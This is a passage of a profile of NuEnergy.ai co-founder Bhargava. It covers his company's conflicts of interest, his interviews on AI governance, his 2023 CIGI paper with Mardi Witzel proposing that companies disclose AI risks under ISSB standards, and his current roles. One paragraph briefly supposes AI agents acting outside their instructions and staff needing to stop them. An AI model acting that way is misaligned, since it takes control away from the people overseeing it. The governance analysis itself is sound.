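NuEnergy.ai is less clearly independent of its clients. It trains the client's staff, helps write the rules, sells the software and may then assess whether the client's AI follows those rules. A bad result could reflect poorly on its own advice or annoy a customer deciding whether to renew. Financial auditors face a similar conflict, which is why many countries restrict the consulting they can sell to companies they audit.

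NuEnergy.ai is better described as an outside adviser than as an independent auditor, at least when it assesses a client's system against a framework it helped write. There is no evidence that it has ever changed a score to please a client. A separate firm could do the final assessment, or the client could publish the framework, weights and results so that others could check them.

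## What has he argued in public, with whom, and what roles does he hold now?

Bhargava argues that organisations should govern AI before it causes harm, and that their boards are responsible for doing so. He made his most detailed argument in a 2023 paper, in which he and Mardi Witzel, then an associate of NuEnergy.ai, proposed that companies report their AI risks to investors. He still runs NuEnergy.ai, and in 2025 he became founding chair of a new AI industry group.

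### What he has said in interviews

Bhargava has made most of his claims in the trade and business press. Each one favours something his company sells, whether training, software or services to government, so his reasons need checking.

Around the start of 2022, Bhargava told the Ottawa Business Journal that "it's never too early to get the guardrails up." He credited Transport Canada, an early customer, with the lesson that nobody should build a superhighway and wait for the first accident before adding barriers. In early 2023 he told IT World Canada that organisations rush AI into their products and then wait for a crisis, and can lose the public's trust as a result. He thought the lack of formal regulation was no reason to delay.

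The comparison with roads is limited because engineers know where barriers belong partly from accidents on other roads, while a new AI system may fail in a way nobody has seen before. Bhargava partly allowed for this by saying that the guardrails would evolve. His advice works best for known problems, such as the racial bias in facial recognition that he raised in 2020.

That year he also told EP&T Magazine that every organisation has a body accountable for its AI, often the board, even if the board assigns the work to managers. He said that legislation tends to lag behind technology and that AI can now influence decisions or perhaps make its own, so boards have to govern machines as well as people. By 2023 he was recommending that boards build on how they already handle cyber risk.

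He is right that a board cannot pass the blame to software. But the comparison with cyber risk makes the job sound easier than it is, because staff usually notice when ransomware locks their files, while a biased hiring program can run unnoticed for years.

Bhargava's answer is measurement, and he said in both 2020 and 2023 that an organisation can't manage AI if it can't measure it. Without repeated measurements, managers can't tell whether a safeguard works or whether a system has drifted. But taken literally, the saying is too strong. Employers manage the honesty of their staff with references, supervision and second signatures, mostly without scoring it, and Bhargava treats trust in people as the model for trust in machines.

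He also holds government to a higher standard than private companies. He told IT World Canada in 2023 that the public is the government's stakeholder and that citizens want transparency. About a year earlier, he said the public sector was ahead of private companies in governing AI, "as it should" be, while companies worried more about their reputations and coming laws.

In 2020 he told consumers to be demanding and to choose suppliers they trust. That advice suggests a further reason, because a pensioner cannot choose a different pension office. By his standard, Employment and Social Development Canada did badly when it withheld most of its documents about NuEnergy.ai's contract.

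### Mardi Witzel

Bhargava and Witzel wrote *AI-Related Risk*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, published in August 2023. The paper's author notes list Witzel as an associate of NuEnergy.ai and a board member of PolyML, a machine learning company. No source calls her a co-founder of NuEnergy.ai.

Witzel is now president and chief executive of PolyML, according to the company. She has also served on an expert group that worked on a trustworthy AI framework for Ontario, and she represents the public on the council of CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body. The accounting role is relevant because her paper with Bhargava is about what companies should report. She also wrote for CIGI with James W. Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer, and Joanna Wajda, an economics researcher, according to CIGI's *About the Authors*.

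Gaston Gonnet, the computer scientist who helped create Maple, chairs PolyML's board. Witzel has ties to both PolyML and NuEnergy.ai, which makes it more likely that this is the Gonnet named on NuEnergy.ai's patent.

### Why the paper treats AI as a financial risk

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance factors. Investors use companies' ESG reports to judge long-term risks that ordinary accounts can miss. These reports might cover a firm's carbon emissions, its handling of customer data and its rules on business ethics. More than 90% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index published sustainability reports by 2021, according to a survey that Witzel and Bhargava cite, but the companies used competing frameworks and the reports varied in quality.

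In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees accounting standards used in over 140 countries, announced a new body, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), to write a common set of rules. Witzel and Bhargava wanted those rules to cover AI.

Their case depends on financial materiality, or whether a matter is important enough to a firm's finances that investors should know about it. The ISSB defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence investors' decisions.

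The paper opens by citing a study which found that intangible assets, such as patents, reputation and customer loyalty, rose from 17% of the S&P 500's market value in 1975 to 84% in 2015. Witzel and Bhargava count AI among these assets because it helps a firm get more from everything else it owns. AI can also cost the firm money through errors, biased decisions, lawsuits or lost customers. These costs may not appear in this year's accounts, but Witzel and Bhargava expect many of them to appear eventually.

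Their main example is Google, whose shares fell 9% in one day in February 2023, wiping out about US$100 billion in value, after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error. This is good evidence that investors can react strongly to AI news, but weak evidence of what AI failures cost ordinary companies. Google was competing for a new market, and a one-day fall reflects traders' expectations as well as any actual loss.

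The paper doesn't claim that every use of AI is material. It predicts that there will be a threshold but doesn't say where it should be.

### What makes AI risk different

Witzel and Bhargava identify four features that set AI risk apart when an organisation puts the technology to use:

- Speed and scale: AI can produce results very quickly and in large numbers, which increases the harm from a bad system as well as the benefit from a good one.
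- AI empowerment: AI gives more power to the people who have access to it and encourages them to automate more decisions.
- The AI life cycle: risks change from data collection through design, deployment and monitoring, and a system can drift after it has passed its tests.
- AI ethics: people expect AI to be fair, explainable, accurate, secure and respectful of privacy, with someone clearly accountable for it.

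The life cycle is the most useful of these for a board, because it explains why one inspection is not enough. In the paper's example, a model trained on winter temperatures will make different predictions from one trained on summer temperatures. The other features are less distinctive. Older software also works at speed and scale, and the ethics entry mainly lists what people want from AI without explaining why it goes wrong.

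The paper also assumes that people will stay in control. It describes machine learning as a tool and finds "nothing super-human about today's AI technology" that should let it escape human direction. As a result, none of its proposed questions cover whether a system has acted outside its instructions or how staff would stop it. A version written for today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, would need questions about both.

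### Gaps in the industry standards

Under the ISSB's draft rules, companies were to consult an older set of standards for industry-specific details. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American body that the ISSB has since absorbed, wrote these standards for 77 industries.

Witzel and Bhargava examined the standard for software and IT services, where they expected the most overlap with AI. Its privacy and security metrics include the number of data breaches and the number of users whose information law enforcement requested. The standard does not cover how a company trained its models, or whether they are accurate, fair and explainable. An employer could therefore report no data breaches while its résumé-screening program rejected good applicants because of their gender.

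The authors then asked whether AI needs separate rules for each industry. A manufacturer may use AI to screen résumés and protect workers on the factory floor as well as to run robots, so it may face a range of AI risks even if a bank might seem to face more. They concluded that AI should be a topic across all industries, with details that vary by industry.

They also thought that developers and users of AI should answer different questions. A developer might explain why it chose its training data, how much energy it uses to train models each year, and whether its product has put a customer in breach of the law. A user might report how it monitors for drift and how often it finds any. They left open whether intensive AI developers should count as a separate industry.

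### What they asked the standards board to do

The paper makes eight recommendations, the central one being that the ISSB should include AI risks and opportunities in its global standards, using both general and industry-specific rules. The board would first have to agree with the people affected on a definition of AI.

Each company would then publish a statement of context explaining whether it develops AI, buys it or hosts it for others. The statement would influence how much more it had to report. A firm with a few low-risk tools could cover them in its ordinary sustainability report, while one that relied heavily on AI, or used it for high-risk decisions, would make separate disclosures. The remaining recommendations are that the ISSB expand its draft questions to cover AI and check the SASB standards for gaps.

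An appendix gives sample questions under the four headings of the ISSB's draft:

| Heading | What a company would disclose about its AI |
|---|---|
| Governance | Which body oversees AI, whether it has the right skills, and how it delegates responsibility for individual projects |
| Strategy | How AI could affect the business model, cash flow and cost of capital |
| Risk management | How the company finds, ranks and monitors AI risks, and whether this is part of its wider risk process |
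| Metrics and targets | Which measures it uses, such as fairness or security, its progress towards its goals, and whether a third party validated the measures |

Investors would learn from these questions who is responsible and whether the company has a process. The questions are less useful for comparing companies, because each firm chooses its own measures and can answer most of the other questions by describing a policy. The paper criticises AI governance for having many principles and few practical measures, but its own proposal only partly fixes this.

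Witzel and Bhargava's advice also came too late to shape the final standard, IFRS S1, and could affect only later standards and revisions. They worked from a draft released in March 2022, but the ISSB issued the final version in June 2023, two months before their paper came out (ISSB, *Sustainability-related risks and opportunities and the disclosure of material information*, 2024).

### Harm that never becomes a cost

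The paper covers only financial risk to the company. If the résumé program rejects hundreds of qualified women who never learn that a program ranked them, they lose the chance of a job. But the company may have nothing material to report if nobody sues, no regulator investigates and it still fills its jobs.

This limit comes from the ISSB's approach as well as from the authors. CPABC, the accounting body for British Columbia, explains in *Improvements in corporate sustainability reporting* that the standards leave out information unlikely to affect a firm's value and put investors ahead of other stakeholders. The accounting firm EY (2024) adds that companies should not ignore their effects on society, which may be material if they could change the company's prospects. This test covers harm that might lead to a lawsuit or a boycott, but not harm likely to stay hidden.

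Witzel and Bhargava acknowledge that one firm's conduct can impose costs on other companies in an investor's portfolio, and that some people want disclosure of effects that do not affect investors. They began with financial materiality because the ISSB was already working that way. This is a sensible way to get a first set of rules adopted, but it works best where laws already make companies pay for the harm they cause, so it cannot replace those laws.

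The paper also discusses two researchers who took other approaches. In 2021 Henrik Skaug Sætra proposed judging AI's effects against the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which include reducing inequality. A year later he proposed a protocol that sorts a company's AI impacts into three scopes and traces where they occur in the supply chain. Because his 2021 framework starts with social goals rather than the firm's value, it could count the harm to the rejected applicants even if that harm never cost the employer money.

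James Brusseau found existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI and proposed a new model based on widely shared principles of AI ethics. Under his model, unfairness could also count as a failure in itself. But investors would have to adopt yet another framework, whereas Witzel and Bhargava wanted to add AI to one that many countries were likely to use. Their approach was more likely to be widely adopted, though Sætra's and Brusseau's were better suited to protecting outsiders.

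All these approaches need investors who care about the answers. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that investors are beginning to treat trustworthy AI as a material business factor.

But investors may worry most about AI's environmental effects, which Witzel and Bhargava did not emphasise. In a study by the investment manager Capital Group, two thirds of institutional investors and intermediaries named the AI boom's environmental consequences as the most significant near-term ESG risk, according to Investment Week's *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (2026). Only one of the 2023 paper's 16 sample questions for developers and users is about energy, and the appendix has none. Pressure from investors could therefore lead companies to report more about their data centres without revealing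 whether their AI treats people fairly.

### Has the standards board taken up AI?

The ISSB has partly taken up AI. On 22 July 2026, all 12 members agreed to revise the six SASB standards for technology and communications companies (ISSB, 2026). The next step was to prepare a draft for public comment.

In ISSB's *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), the board's staff gave several reasons for the choice, including the spread of AI in these companies' products and operations and its effects on their workers, as well as data privacy, cybersecurity, and the need for energy and water. Investors had asked for better disclosure from the sector, which made up 38% of the S&P Global 1200 index by market value in April 2026.

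This is close to the review of the SASB standards that Witzel and Bhargava requested in their paper, but it covers only one sector. The staff had also offered the board the option of revising one or more topics, possibly including AI, across all industries. That would have been closer to what Witzel and Bhargava wanted, since it could have covered a bank or a manufacturer that uses AI. The staff recommended the single sector instead, partly because companies and investors had found it hard to comment on changes to many industries at once.

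The ISSB's 2026 report to its oversight committee also listed no separate AI project among the board's activities from mid-February to the end of May. The board plans to consult in 2027 on its future priorities, which could give supporters of a cross-industry AI topic another chance. Nothing suggests that the CIGI paper influenced the July decision.

### His current roles

Bhargava is co-founder, chief executive and lead faculty at NuEnergy.ai, according to his Ivey Business School profile. "Lead faculty" refers to the company's own training courses, not a university post. Ivey, where he took his MBA, also lists him in its directory of AI Fellows, but his entry describes no duties for the role.

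According to the same profile, he has been founding chair of the Canadian AI Sovereignty & Innovation Cluster (CAISIC) since 2025. Its best-documented activity is an online meeting planned for 22 October 2025, at which AI companies, researchers and investors could advise members of a federal task force on AI strategy. Mary Wells, a dean at the University of Waterloo, was to lead the discussion, and CAISIC's event page shows that 55 people signed up. The organisers asked participants to fill in a survey on Canada's missed opportunities and their own biggest obstacles, and promised to share the results with the task force.

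The evidence that Bhargava chairs the group comes from his Ivey profile, as the event page does not name him. CAISIC does not appear to have published a list of its members or funders. Its influence is hard to judge. Sovereignty is one of the main themes of ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, but the government had received more than 11,000 submissions, and concern about dependence on foreign technology was widespread.

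CAISIC's name makes it easy to confuse with Canada's Global Innovation Clusters, but there is no evidence that it belongs to that programme or receives money from it. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* explains that the clusters receive federal money to carry out parts of the country's AI strategy. The programme's AI cluster is Scale AI, a separate business-led consortium, according to ventureLAB's *ScaleAI*.

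Bhargava has also served on the board of The Royal, the Ottawa hospital that profiled him before NuEnergy.ai existed. His Ivey profile describes him as "recently" chair of the board's innovation committee, so that role has ended.

IT World Canada called him NuEnergy.ai's "executive chairman" in an early 2023 article but chief executive later that year, as did the CIGI paper in August. He may have been executive chairman briefly, but no source names anyone else as chief executive, and the article may have been wrong.
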